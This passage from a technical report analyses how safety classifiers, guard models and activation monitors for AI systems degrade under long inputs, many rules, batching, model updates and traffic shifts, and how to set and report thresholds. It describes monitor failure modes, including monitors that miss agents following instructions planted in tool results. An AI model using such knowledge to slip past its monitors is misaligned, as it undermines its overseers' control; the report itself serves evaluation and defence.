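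### Refusing, failing and giving up

The task completion scores make this explanation more plausible. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 80% to 40%. Grok's score on harmful tasks also collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. It could no longer do many of the tasks it had stopped refusing, so its lower refusal rate did not mean it did more harm.

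Some of GPT-4.1-nano's additional refusals may have had nothing to do with harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered them. An agent that finds a task surrounded by 200,000 random tokens might reply that it cannot help with the message, and a judge looking for refusals could count that as one, even though the reply, like a guard model's unparseable output, contains no verdict on the task. Even a real refusal may come from a safety filter applied by the company that provides access to the model, rather than from the model itself.

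The judging also varied between models. GPT-5 often proposes a harmless alternative instead of refusing. The standard judge missed these replies, so Hadeliya and colleagues used a larger judge for GPT-5 and instructed it to count them as refusals. GPT-5's high refusal rate therefore isn't strictly comparable with the other models' rates.

A small share of refusals came after the agent had already made at least one tool call, and that share grew with padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. For example, an agent might search for material for a fraud and then decline to send the message. Counting such a refusal as a full hit overstates the protection, so evaluators should report immediate and delayed refusals separately.

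The type of padding also matters for false alarms. Padding made of other task descriptions included harmful ones, with an instruction to ignore them. An agent that refuses a harmless task with this padding may be reacting to a harmful request in the padding. Random tokens avoid this problem, but deployed agents seldom read 200,000 random tokens.

### Prohibitions that fade while other instructions hold

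*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* compared rules that forbid something with rules that require something, in 4,416 trials on 12 models. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. The requirements served as a control for general failure, showing that these models had not stopped following instructions altogether, whereas Grok 4 Fast may have.

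The control is incomplete. According to the study, when a model obeys a requirement, its replies become examples it can imitate later, but obeying a prohibition leaves no such examples. The models may therefore have scored 100% by copying their earlier replies rather than by still using the rule itself. A score at the ceiling can also hide a moderate decline.

These rates also do not distinguish a loss of discrimination from a shift in the criterion. A model that breaks a prohibition more often may have become worse at recognising which actions the rule covers, or it may still recognise them but require a clearer case before holding back. Distinguishing the two would require testing the model on allowed actions that resemble the forbidden ones. If it wrongly avoided these at the fifth turn but no longer did by the sixteenth, while breaking the prohibition more often, its criterion would have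 shifted.

System prompts could help with the same diagnosis for agents with padded inputs. An evaluator could run harmful and harmless tasks at each length under several prompts, from one that favours answering to one that favours refusing. Each prompt gives a pair of refusal rates, and the pairs at each length trace part of an ROC curve. If the pairs from long inputs fall on the curve for short ones, only the criterion has moved. If they fall below it, the agent has lost discrimination. However, padding may also weaken the system prompt's influence, and the prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study changed average d′ by about 0.2 by themselves, so a gap of that size between the curves would be weak evidence of lost discrimination.

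## Many rules or many items at once

Here, a safety classifier's load means the number of judgements it makes relative to the computation it spends on them. Load can be high even when the input is short. It increases when an operator asks the classifier to check 50 rules instead of five, to judge 25 comments in one call, or to answer without first reasoning in writing. High event rates and demands on memory can lower discrimination in people, but that does not show how load affects a language model.

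There is little direct evidence on safety classifiers. None of the experiments below varies the number of rules or items at a fixed input length and reports both hits and false alarms.

### Separating load from length

Extra rules and items make the prompt longer, so if a classifier does worse with 50 rules than with five, the cause could be the number of rules it must apply or the length of the prompt. An evaluator can separate these causes by keeping all 50 rules in the prompt and asking for verdicts on either five of them or all 50. Likewise, the prompt can always contain 25 comments, with the classifier grading either one or all of them. To test whether the unused rules themselves interfere, the evaluator can replace them with text of equal length that sets no rules.

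The extra rules should be ones that no test item breaks, so that the correct answers stay the same. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lengthened some of its policies this way. The evaluator should then score only the original rules, because every extra check is another chance for a false alarm, as with chunks. The order of the rules should also stay fixed. Shuffling them lowered the accuracy of one guard model, DynaGuard-8B, from 81.65% to 74.23% (*LPG*, 2026).

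Computation is easier to vary, because the evaluator can turn written reasoning on or off without changing the input.

### A gate that checks 23 rules

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested classifiers for a policy gate, a program that checks each action a coding agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Beno works at Agent Approve, which is developing such a gate, and used the results to choose its models and default rules.

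The data set contains 2,643 synthetic actions, such as running a command or sending a message. GPT-6 wrote and labelled them, and Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled them without seeing the first labels. The two agreed on 99.9% of labels, and models also settled the rest. The main results cover 23 rules against hazards such as permanent deletion, and come from 1,108 actions that Beno set aside before testing.

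Beno tested two general-purpose models and 22 decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing text. Most of them received all the rules in one request, and a rule fired if its probability was at least 0.5. When each rule was only a one-sentence definition, the eight leading models caught 85–90% of violations but interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions. Across all the models in this comparison, the share of harmless actions interrupted ranged from 9.9% to 50%.

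Beno then added examples and counterexamples to each definition. Under the rule against permanent deletion, for instance, removing a temporary folder counts as a violation, but moving it to the trash does not. With these additions, the recall of a decision model called Jev 1.14 rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and its unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

These two improvements should not go into one d′ calculation, because recall counts violations of individual rules, while the interruption rate counts harmless actions on which any of the 23 rules fired. Combining them would make d′ appear to rise by 2.0. The table pairs each rate with its proper counterpart. The d′ and c values are calculated here from the published rates, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread.

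| What is counted | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rule judgements | 89.3% → 98.2% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 3.2 → 4.5 | 0.36 → 0.15 |
| Whole actions | 96.9% → 98.7% | 30.6% → 4.8% | 2.4 → 3.9 | −0.68 → −0.28 |

The first row is more reliable, because in the second a hit requires the right rule to fire, but any rule can cause a false alarm. In both rows, hits rose and false alarms fell. Moving the 0.5 cut-off could not have done this, because it shifts both rates in the same direction. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. Recall rose in all 23 that Beno compared, and the false-alarm rate fell in 21.

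However, the pooled rates could improve in this way without better discrimination on any rule. Suppose a model has a d′ of 4 on each of two equally common rules, but flags too readily under one (c = −1) and too rarely under the other (c = +1). Its pooled hit rate is 92% and its pooled false-alarm rate is 8%. If clearer wording moves c to 0 for both rules, the pooled rates become 97.7% and 2.3%. The pooled d′ rises from 2.8 to 4.0, although d′ for each rule is still 4.

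Something like this may explain part of Beno's result, since Beno observes that the models drew the line inconsistently when rules were broad. An AUC for each rule would show how much discrimination improved. An operator could also set a separate threshold for each rule, using the bare definitions, and check how much of the gain from adding examples remains.

The labels also favour the longer rules, because the labels follow a detailed rulebook, which the example-writing models had read. As Beno acknowledges, some "misses" under the short definitions may be reasonable narrower readings of the rule. The examples may therefore have clarified where the boundary lies rather than made the classifiers better at recognising dangerous actions. The improvement still carried over to 16 new scenarios, where Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6% and its false-alarm rate fell from 3.2% to 1.2%.

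### Wording, length and the number of rules

Beno's main comparison used the same number of rules with and without examples, so it tests wording, not load. It shows that an operator whose gate raises too many false alarms with 23 rules may be able to fix the problem by rewriting the rules instead of removing some.

Beno also tested shorter requests with the same rules. In an earlier format, every question repeated the same general instructions, which made up about three quarters of one sample request. Sending the instructions only once raised recall in 11 models and lowered it in 12.

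The two largest changes in recall were almost entirely threshold shifts. When the repeated instructions were removed, Classify-1's recall fell from 72.9% to 61.8% and its false-alarm rate fell from 9.1% to 5.5%. Solar Decide Flash's recall rose from 60.8% to 67.5% and its false-alarm rate rose from 3.5% to 5.9%. In both models, d′ changed by less than 0.1. Judged by recall alone, Classify-1 would have seemed to get worse and Solar Decide Flash to get better. Solar Decide, a related model, did lose some discrimination. Its recall stayed at about 72% while its false-alarm rate rose from 2.2% to 3.9%, which lowers d′ by about 0.3. Beno ran the two formats on different dates, so changes in the hosted models may have contributed.

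Tests of longer or more complex policies don't show whether guard models lose discrimination or shift their threshold. Feng and colleagues tested guard models on policies with 1 to 100 rules, but their main results pool all policy lengths. *SafePyramid* (2026) asked guard models to list every rule that a conversation broke. Guards built to accept custom policies were competitive only at the simplest level, and their performance collapsed when rules depended on one another. The main score measures how closely a model's list matches the correct one, so missed rules and wrongly added rules both lower it.

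### Many items in one call

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, provide the best evidence on batches. They had five open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) grade 2,000 social-media comments for harm on a five-point scale. The models graded each comment alone and in random batches of 25. The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | AUC, alone → in batches | Comments flagged, alone → in batches |
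|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 0.827 → 0.835 | 49% → 31% |
| Granite | 0.824 → 0.834 | 59% → 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.781 → 0.777 | 58% → 60% |
| GLM-4 | 0.805 → 0.772 | 48% → 48% |

When given comments in batches, Gemma-4 and Granite flagged far fewer of them but ranked them as well as before, so their thresholds had effectively risen. GLM-4 flagged the same share but ranked the comments less well, which points to a modest loss of discrimination. An operator who monitored only the number of flags would worry about Gemma-4 and Granite and miss the decline in GLM-4's ranking.

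The AUCs come from a five-point grade, so small differences may reflect how often a model gives two comments the same grade. Xie and Alanwar also do not report separate hit and false-alarm rates for these conditions.

Batching also made individual verdicts less consistent. For the five models, 13–16% of harm decisions changed when the same comments were assigned to a different random batch. This sounds like a serious loss of ability, but small disturbances to the scores can change many verdicts. If D is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the rest of the batch, and the threshold is at the median score, the share of decisions that differ between two random batches is

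arccos(1 − D)/π

When D is 1%, 4.5% of decisions differ, and when D is 10%, 14.4% do. Yet removing that 10% would raise d′ by less than a tenth in a classifier with an AUC of about 0.8. The share of changed decisions is therefore a poor measure of lost discrimination, though it matters to someone whose comment is removed because of the other items classified with it.

Resetting the threshold only partly reconciles batched verdicts with single ones. Xie and Alanwar took the majority verdict from 15 random batches and adjusted the threshold so that batches flagged as many comments as single grading did. For Gemma-4 and Granite, this removed about half of the disagreement with single grading on harm. The rest came from the models flagging different comments, which did not always make the verdicts worse.

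Batching changes verdicts partly because of length and partly because a model's earlier verdicts influence its later ones. Xie and Alanwar replaced the verdicts a model had already written for earlier items with verdicts from another batch, leaving all the comments in place. This changed 7–23% of decisions on the next item across the harm task and a task of grading school answers. A model reading one long document is not subject to this influence because it has no earlier verdicts.

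### When both error rates get worse

*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates for a different task, choosing research abstracts for a medical review. The researchers gave four models between 1 and 790 abstracts at a time. The full set of 790 contained 93 relevant abstracts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still found 98% of them when it received the whole set in one prompt.

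When the batch size rose from 200 to 400, GPT-5 mini's hit rate fell from 88% to 48% and its false-alarm rate rose from 2–4% to 8%. Taken at face value, these averages mean that d′ fell from about 3 to 1.4. But the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate at 400 is 0% to 19%. If d′ had stayed at 3, a hit rate of 48% would go with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which is inside that interval, so a threshold shift could still explain the change. The interval is wide because the ten runs differed greatly, and results for each run would be more informative than their average. The larger batches also made the prompts longer, so either the number of items or the prompt length could be responsible.

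Stable accuracy doesn't rule out a threshold shift. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, found that six of eight models stayed within two percentage points of their single-item accuracy when given up to 100 tweets at once. A model could stay that close while missing more of the tweets it should flag if it also raised fewer false alarms, as Gemma-4 and Granite probably did.

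Some models fail to return usable verdicts when given a batch of items. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), Gemma 4 26B gave unusable responses for 72% of the items in one political-science task when it received them in batches of ten. In Fagerberg and colleagues' test, GPT-5 returned no valid table for batches of 400 abstracts. An evaluator should count these failures separately, as with unparseable verdicts on long inputs, because smaller batches may fix them.

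### Less computation per decision

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that reason in writing before their verdict with classifiers that answer at once. They trained Llama-3-8B, a fairly small and old model, to detect unsafe prompts and responses, and tested it on nine datasets. Reasoning improved its overall accuracy, but with false alarms limited to 1%, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

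The 26-point difference at a 1% false-alarm rate reflects how well the scores separate harmful items from the harmless items that look most suspicious. A shifted threshold can't explain it, because the comparison already resets the threshold. Nor is it a general loss of discrimination, because reasoning did better at higher false-alarm rates. The two ROC curves therefore cross, and which classifier discriminates better depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

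Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the probability the model assigned to a harmless message being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A threshold high enough to exclude such confident mistakes also excludes many correct flags.

This also makes d′ misleading. At the default threshold, the reasoning classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe items with 15.3% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The usual formula then predicts a hit rate of about 28% at 1% false alarms, twice the measured 13.8%. An operator deciding whether to save computation by turning reasoning off should rely on the measured hit rates. If the budget allows both modes, combining their scores may be better still. Chegini and colleagues found that a simple combination kept the accuracy of reasoning and recovered the higher hit rate at low false-alarm rates.

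## Embedding drift and resetting the threshold

Some safety classifiers take embeddings as input, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. When developers update the language model, its embeddings change, and a classifier trained on the old ones may start making mistakes even though it hasn't changed. A new threshold can fix this if the update only shifted the classifier's scores, but not if harmful and harmless texts now get similar scores.

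### A classifier reduced to guessing

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported an extreme case of mixed-up scores. They used two Qwen models to compute embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained logistic regression on these embeddings, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers into a probability. They then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier. AUC hardly changed at noise levels (σ) below 0.01, but it fell from 85% to 50% at 0.02, and more noise made little further difference.

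If toxic and harmless comments have the same distribution of scores, every threshold flags the same share of both. To catch 90% of toxic comments, an operator would also have to flag 90% of harmless ones. An AUC of 50% can also come from an ROC curve that is above the chance line in some places and below it in others. Some thresholds would then do slightly better than guessing, but the classifier's accuracy of 51.7% gives no sign of that.

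The classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to whichever label it chooses, fell by only 14%, from an average of 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8, though their other figures imply about 80%. Noise pushes scores in both directions, so many comments cross the boundary between the labels and end up no closer to it than before. An operator who watched only average confidence could easily miss the collapse.

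### How far the embeddings turned

Random noise with a σ of 0.02 turns an embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. The noise adds a separate random value, with standard deviation σ, to each of the d numbers in the embedding. The squares of these values add up to about dσ², so the noise has a length of about σ√d. With 896 numbers, that is 0.02 × 29.9, or 0.60. The embedding has a length of 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to it, which gives the turn of about 31 degrees. A turn of 1 degree would take a σ of about 0.0006, far below the level at which AUC collapsed. The paper's own signal-to-noise calculation uses a dσ² of 0.36, which is the square of 0.60.

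They also tried adding one fixed vector to every embedding and rotating all the embeddings together. The same σ means something different for each kind of drift. The angles below were calculated for this report from the published formulas, assuming 896-number embeddings.

| Drift | Turn at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random noise for each comment | 31° | 77° |
| One fixed vector added to every comment | 1.1° | 8.5° |
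| One rotation applied to every comment | 1.8° | 13.5° |

AUC reportedly ended between 46% and 52% under all three kinds of drift. The result for the fixed vector is hard to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every weighted sum, apart from a small effect of rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards. The comments should therefore keep almost the same order, AUC should barely change, and a new threshold should repair the classifier. Perhaps the program did something other than what the formula describes, and rerunning the published code could settle that. Until someone does, the result for random noise is safer to rely on.

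### What real updates do

Random noise simulates a model update poorly because it shifts each comment's embedding independently, whereas an update changes the one model that embeds every comment. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may cause a different kind of drift and that its size in production is unknown.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how real model updates affect activation probes, which also depend on a model's internal numbers. The probes were meant to detect content such as harmful requests and personal data in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered the median AUC by only 0.002 to 0.006. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.037 to 0.057 and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. These losses are much smaller than a collapse to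 chance.

The loss was larger at low false-alarm rates. For the probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUC fell by 0.024 across all updates, but the median hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. Resetting the threshold cannot recover that drop in hit rate.

However, most of the information had survived the updates. In a smaller check, Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. A second method needed no labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, though a probe counted as repaired once it had regained half its lost AUC or risen above 0.70.

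In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) instead made probes that depend less on one model's coordinates. They described each activation by its angles to several hundred fixed reference examples, and these probes held up better after updates than ordinary ones. Such a probe can also be used on a different model without new labels, though less well. On one set of harmful conversations, AUC was 94.9% on the original model and 86.4% on others. All these methods change the scores rather than the threshold.

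### Calibrated probabilities

The word "calibration" has two meanings here. Calibrating a threshold means choosing it from data. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that 80% of the texts it rates as 80% likely to be harmful are harmful. A classifier can be calibrated in both senses and still discriminate poorly.

A classifier that gives every text a 50% probability of being harmful is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, but its AUC is 50%. Another classifier might give every harmful text 2% and every harmless text 1%. Its probabilities are badly wrong, but a threshold of 1.5% separates the two groups without error.

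Sahoo and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which grew from 1.2 to 22.6 percentage points. At 90% confidence, the disturbed classifier was right 56% of the time. An engineer could correct this by replacing each probability with the observed frequency of toxic comments at that score, but nearly every comment would then get a probability of around 50%. This would remove the overconfidence without making the classifier any better at finding toxic comments.

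Probabilities can also become miscalibrated without a loss of discrimination. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on data that is half harmful, and an operator then uses it on traffic that is 1% harmful. Only about 8% of the texts it rates at 90% will be harmful. The classifier still ranks texts as before, so the operator only needs to choose a threshold that suits the new traffic.

### Choosing a threshold from harmless inputs

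To recalibrate a threshold, an operator collects recent inputs, has people label them, and looks for the cut-off that gives an acceptable error rate. With few inputs, the error rate observed on them is an unreliable guide to the rate on new ones. Conformal methods correct for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used one called conformal risk control. To limit false alarms to a share ε of harmless inputs, it works as follows:

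1. Score n recent harmless inputs.
2. For each possible threshold, count the number k of these inputs that score above it.
3. Keep the thresholds for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most ε.
4. Use the lowest of them, because it catches the most harmful inputs.

Suppose an operator has 19 harmless inputs and accepts a false alarm rate of up to 10%. The five highest scores are 0.91, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.47. If the threshold flags k of the 19 inputs, (k + 1)/20 must be at most 0.10, so k can be at most 1. A threshold of 0.74 flags only the input that scored 0.91. Any lower threshold would flag at least two inputs, and (2 + 1)/20 is 15%, so the operator chooses 0.74.

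The rule works because the next harmless input, if it comes from the same source as the 19, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.74 only if it takes one of the top two places, and the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration inputs and the new input does not change how likely the whole set is. The theorem as stated in *CARE* (2026) also requires an error that lies between 0 and 1 and moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The method does not need normal curves or calibrated probabilities. *CORA* (2026), which applies it to agents that operate mobile phones, notes that the bound holds "regardless of the model's raw calibration quality".

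The bound applies to the average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 19 inputs, about 42% of such sets give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%, and about 8% give one whose rate exceeds 20%. A stricter method keeps the true rate under the limit in, say, 95% of calibration sets. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that this takes at least 59 independent harmless inputs for a 5% limit. By the same formula, a 1% limit takes 299. With fewer inputs, no threshold qualifies, and the rule leaves the monitor switched off.

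### The error that the threshold does not control

The procedure above uses no harmful inputs, so it doesn't guarantee any particular hit rate. If an operator applied it to the classifier that Sahoo and colleagues reduced to guessing, false alarms would stay within the guaranteed 10%, but the classifier would catch only about 10% of toxic comments.

Schirmer and colleagues found the same thing in less extreme form in experiments presented at an ICML 2026 workshop. Their monitor receives a safety score after each step of a model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. In tests on two sets of harmful conversations, it kept false alarms within the chosen limit on both. It caught nearly all the harmful outputs when the scores came from a classifier trained for that task, but fewer than 80% when they came from Llama Guard, a general guard model.

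The gap was larger when the monitor had to spot wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a monitor using scores from a model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. A monitor using the solving model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, caught about half. An evaluator who reported only that false alarms were within the limit would have rated the two monitors as equally good.

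An operator can instead control misses by applying the same method to harmful inputs. Schirmer and colleagues also did this, and misses stayed within the limit, but false alarms became frequent when the limit was low. If an operator holds one error rate steady after a classifier loses discrimination, the whole loss appears as an increase in the other error rate. A report on a recalibrated classifier therefore needs to include the error rate that the threshold does not control, measured on fresh data.

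It should also give the denominator of the controlled rate. *CORA* limits the number of harmful actions carried out as a share of all proposed actions. If 1% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, a system that blocks nothing meets a 1% limit even though its hit rate is zero.

### When traffic no longer resembles the calibration data

Exchangeability fails when the inputs change after calibration, which is when a classifier is most likely to need a new threshold. Gao tested monitors that predict whether an agent will carry out instructions planted in the tool results it reads. One monitor's threshold came from 100 harmless cases, with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was at most 8.9%. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

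Gao distinguishes this mismatch from two other reasons a threshold may fail, which are scores that do not separate harmful from harmless cases well enough and too few calibration cases. Each calls for a different response. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, another monitor for the same agent caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions, despite an AUC of 0.92 over individual attempts. More calibration data would not necessarily have helped. In a separate test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few for any threshold. The monitor raised no alarms, which Gao rightly does not count as a false-alarm rate of zero.

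*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a system meant to adapt automatically to changed traffic. It compares the distribution of recent scores with a stored sample and raises an alarm when they differ. This needs no labels, but it can't distinguish a failing classifier from one whose scores correctly reflect a change in traffic. In Leong's tests, harmless prompts gave way to mostly harmful ones, so a working classifier's scores should have changed.

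After an alarm, the system uses conformal prediction to give each input a set of plausible labels: "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. It abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. The target coverage, or share of sets that contain the correct label, is 90%. To adjust to the new traffic, the system gives more weight to calibration examples with similar embeddings.

The table gives coverage on the new traffic without and then with this adjustment, calculated here from the published differences. Before the change, every classifier had coverage of 88–92%.

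| Classifier | Public jailbreak prompts | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts with adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

The adjustment worked for DeBERTa on two kinds of change and did little for the other three classifiers. It relies on a small model trained to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. For those three classifiers, this model separated them perfectly, because each embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers and there were only a few hundred examples. No calibration example then resembled the new traffic, so all of them got the same minimum weight and the adjustment did nothing. The small gains that remain come at least partly from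 a detail of the formula. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before the adjustment raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure whether compression also restores coverage after the other changes.

Even where the adjustment raised coverage, it may not have improved decisions. All of Leong's calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so coverage on the new traffic is a hit rate, the share of harmful prompts whose set includes "harmful". The system includes that label when the classifier's probability of harm is at least 1 − q, where q is a cut-off learned from the calibration examples. If the adjustment raises q from 0.2 to 0.6, the required probability drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and coverage rises as it would with any lower threshold. But prompts with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6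 now get both labels, which always counts as correct and makes the system abstain. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained or how many harmless prompts would also have received the label "harmful". DeBERTa's rise in coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% could therefore come from a lower threshold alone. The paper is also one researcher's work, and its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one.

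Before recalibrating, an operator should check that the scores are genuine. Leong asked three reasoning models to rate 100 prompts but limited each reply to 16 tokens. The models used up the limit on reasoning and gave no valid scores. A program that reads an empty reply as a default score would hide this failure.

### Separate thresholds for long inputs

A threshold set only on short inputs guarantees nothing about long ones, because the two are not exchangeable. Suppose filler lowers every score, and the two highest scores among 19 long harmless inputs are 0.58 and 0.41. The procedure then gives a threshold of 0.41. The threshold of 0.74 from the short inputs would have flagged none of the 19, and the classifier would have needlessly missed harmful inputs. For a probe that takes the highest token score, filler raises scores instead, and the old threshold produces many false alarms.

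Mixing short and long inputs in one calibration set does not solve the problem, because the bound then applies only to the mixture. If a tenth of the inputs are long, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless short inputs and 41% of harmless long ones still meets a 5% limit overall. Gao observed that false-positive rates also varied by type of task. One text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack, although few such cases were available.

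The operator can instead divide inputs into length bands and run the procedure in each. Every band needs its own harmless examples, at least 59 for a 5% limit with 95% confidence, so using many narrow bands requires a lot of examples. When the monitor checks a session repeatedly, the relevant score is the highest one in the session. Schirmer and colleagues likewise calibrate on whole sequences, but they use one threshold for every step. They describe this as a limitation because scores may change systematically as a sequence grows.

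## How an evaluation should test and report the difference

To distinguish lost discrimination from a shifted threshold, an evaluator has to measure harmless items as carefully as harmful ones and record more than the classifier's verdicts. The steps below work for any change in conditions, such as longer inputs, more rules or a model update.

1. Choose the false-alarm rate for the comparison and the smallest loss of hits that would matter.
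2. Collect one set of harmful and harmless items, and make a version of every item for each length or load.
3. Include hard harmless items, such as the nurse's question about lethal doses, and also report them as a separate group.
4. Run the classifier as deployed, and save its score and raw output for every item.
5. Count unparseable outputs, refusals and truncated inputs separately.
6. Report hits and false alarms at the deployed threshold.
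7. Reset the threshold in each condition to give the chosen false-alarm rate, and report hits again.
8. Compute a confidence interval for each difference, and apply a decision rule fixed in advance.

It also helps to write down beforehand which quantity is expected to change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers of other systems' recommendations, predicts that longer traces will make an overseer more inclined to reject, and so to raise false alarms on correct work, without necessarily lowering d′. If a prediction this specific fails, the failure is informative, whereas almost any result fits the prediction that "performance will drop".

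### The same items in every condition

If the long inputs contain different harmful passages from the short ones, some of the difference in hit rate may come from the passages. Using the same passages at both lengths removes this problem and makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the hit rate falls from 90% to 85%, with 200 harmful passages at each length. If the two sets of passages are different, the 95% interval for the fall is about ±6.5 points. If they are the same, and 12 verdicts change from hit to miss and two from miss to hit, the interval is about ±3.6 points.

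The harmless items need the same treatment as the harmful ones, including the same filler and positions. Otherwise a classifier could separate the two groups by their padding. Dong and colleagues checked their own questions for similar clues by training a simple classifier on the wording alone, and it did no better than chance on situations and tools that were not in its training data. They also paired questions that mention the same tool but have opposite answers. A model that doesn't use the situation scores both questions about equally, while a model whose threshold for yes is merely too low may approve both but still gives a higher score to the one whose correct answer is yes. Pairing a harmful transcript with a closely matched harmless one allows the same check on a monitor.

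If some outputs contain no verdict, the evaluation should calculate the results in two ways. The first treats those outputs as the deployed system would, for example by letting the input through. The second excludes an item from every condition if any version of it lacks a usable output, so that all conditions contain the same items. The evaluation should also count truncated inputs separately, because the classifier can't detect a harmful passage that the program cut off.

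### Results at two thresholds

Results at the deployed threshold show what users and operators will experience, and a comparison at matched false-alarm rates shows how much of any change a new threshold could undo. Reporting only one of these can hide a serious failure.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of activation probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying language model while keeping the prompts, probes and thresholds fixed. In the worst of 18 main tests, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. But AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test where the false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved. In a wider set of tests across model layers, a warning rule based on AUC detected only 1.9% of such changes. A rule that estimated the new false-alarm rate from the scores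 of stored harmless prompts detected 91.8% and correctly gave no warning in 89.8% of the other cases.

An evaluator can judge a proposed repair in the same way. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of models that detect hazards in construction images, plots the curve of results that moving the threshold alone would give. It counts an intervention as an improvement only if its result lies above that curve. By this standard, a new prompt that increases hits is not an improvement if a lower threshold would have increased them as much for the same number of false alarms.

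The comparison also works when only one of two classifiers gives scores. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening biological designs, compares language models with a gate that scores genetic sequences by setting the gate to each model's false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 4.8, under one way of reading its answers, caught 28.1% of the harmful records with 1.5% false alarms, while the gate caught 92.1% at the same false-alarm rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised no false alarms under the measure used, so the comparison was undefined.

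### Scores from monitors that answer yes or no

A monitor that answers only yes or no can still provide graded evidence, usually best taken from the probability of each possible answer. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model adapted to a local linguistic context, derives its scores from the log-probability of the first output token, "safe" or "unsafe". This requires no extra pass over the input, but many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities. The probabilities also tend to cluster near 0 and 1 in monitors that reason before answering.

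Any model can give a numerical rating, but models often give the same few ratings to many inputs. If 3% of harmless inputs get the top rating of 100, no cut-off gives a false-alarm rate between 0% and 3%. A monitor limited to 1% false alarms must then flag nothing, so its hit rate is zero. Chegini and colleagues found this when they tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with reasoning turned off and false alarms limited to 1%. The model's stated confidence gave no hits on five of nine data sets. Its average hit rate was 10.0%, compared with 30.6% for answer probabilities. The two kinds of score still ranked the examples similarly overall, with an average correlation above 0.8, so the problem was mainly the coarse scale.

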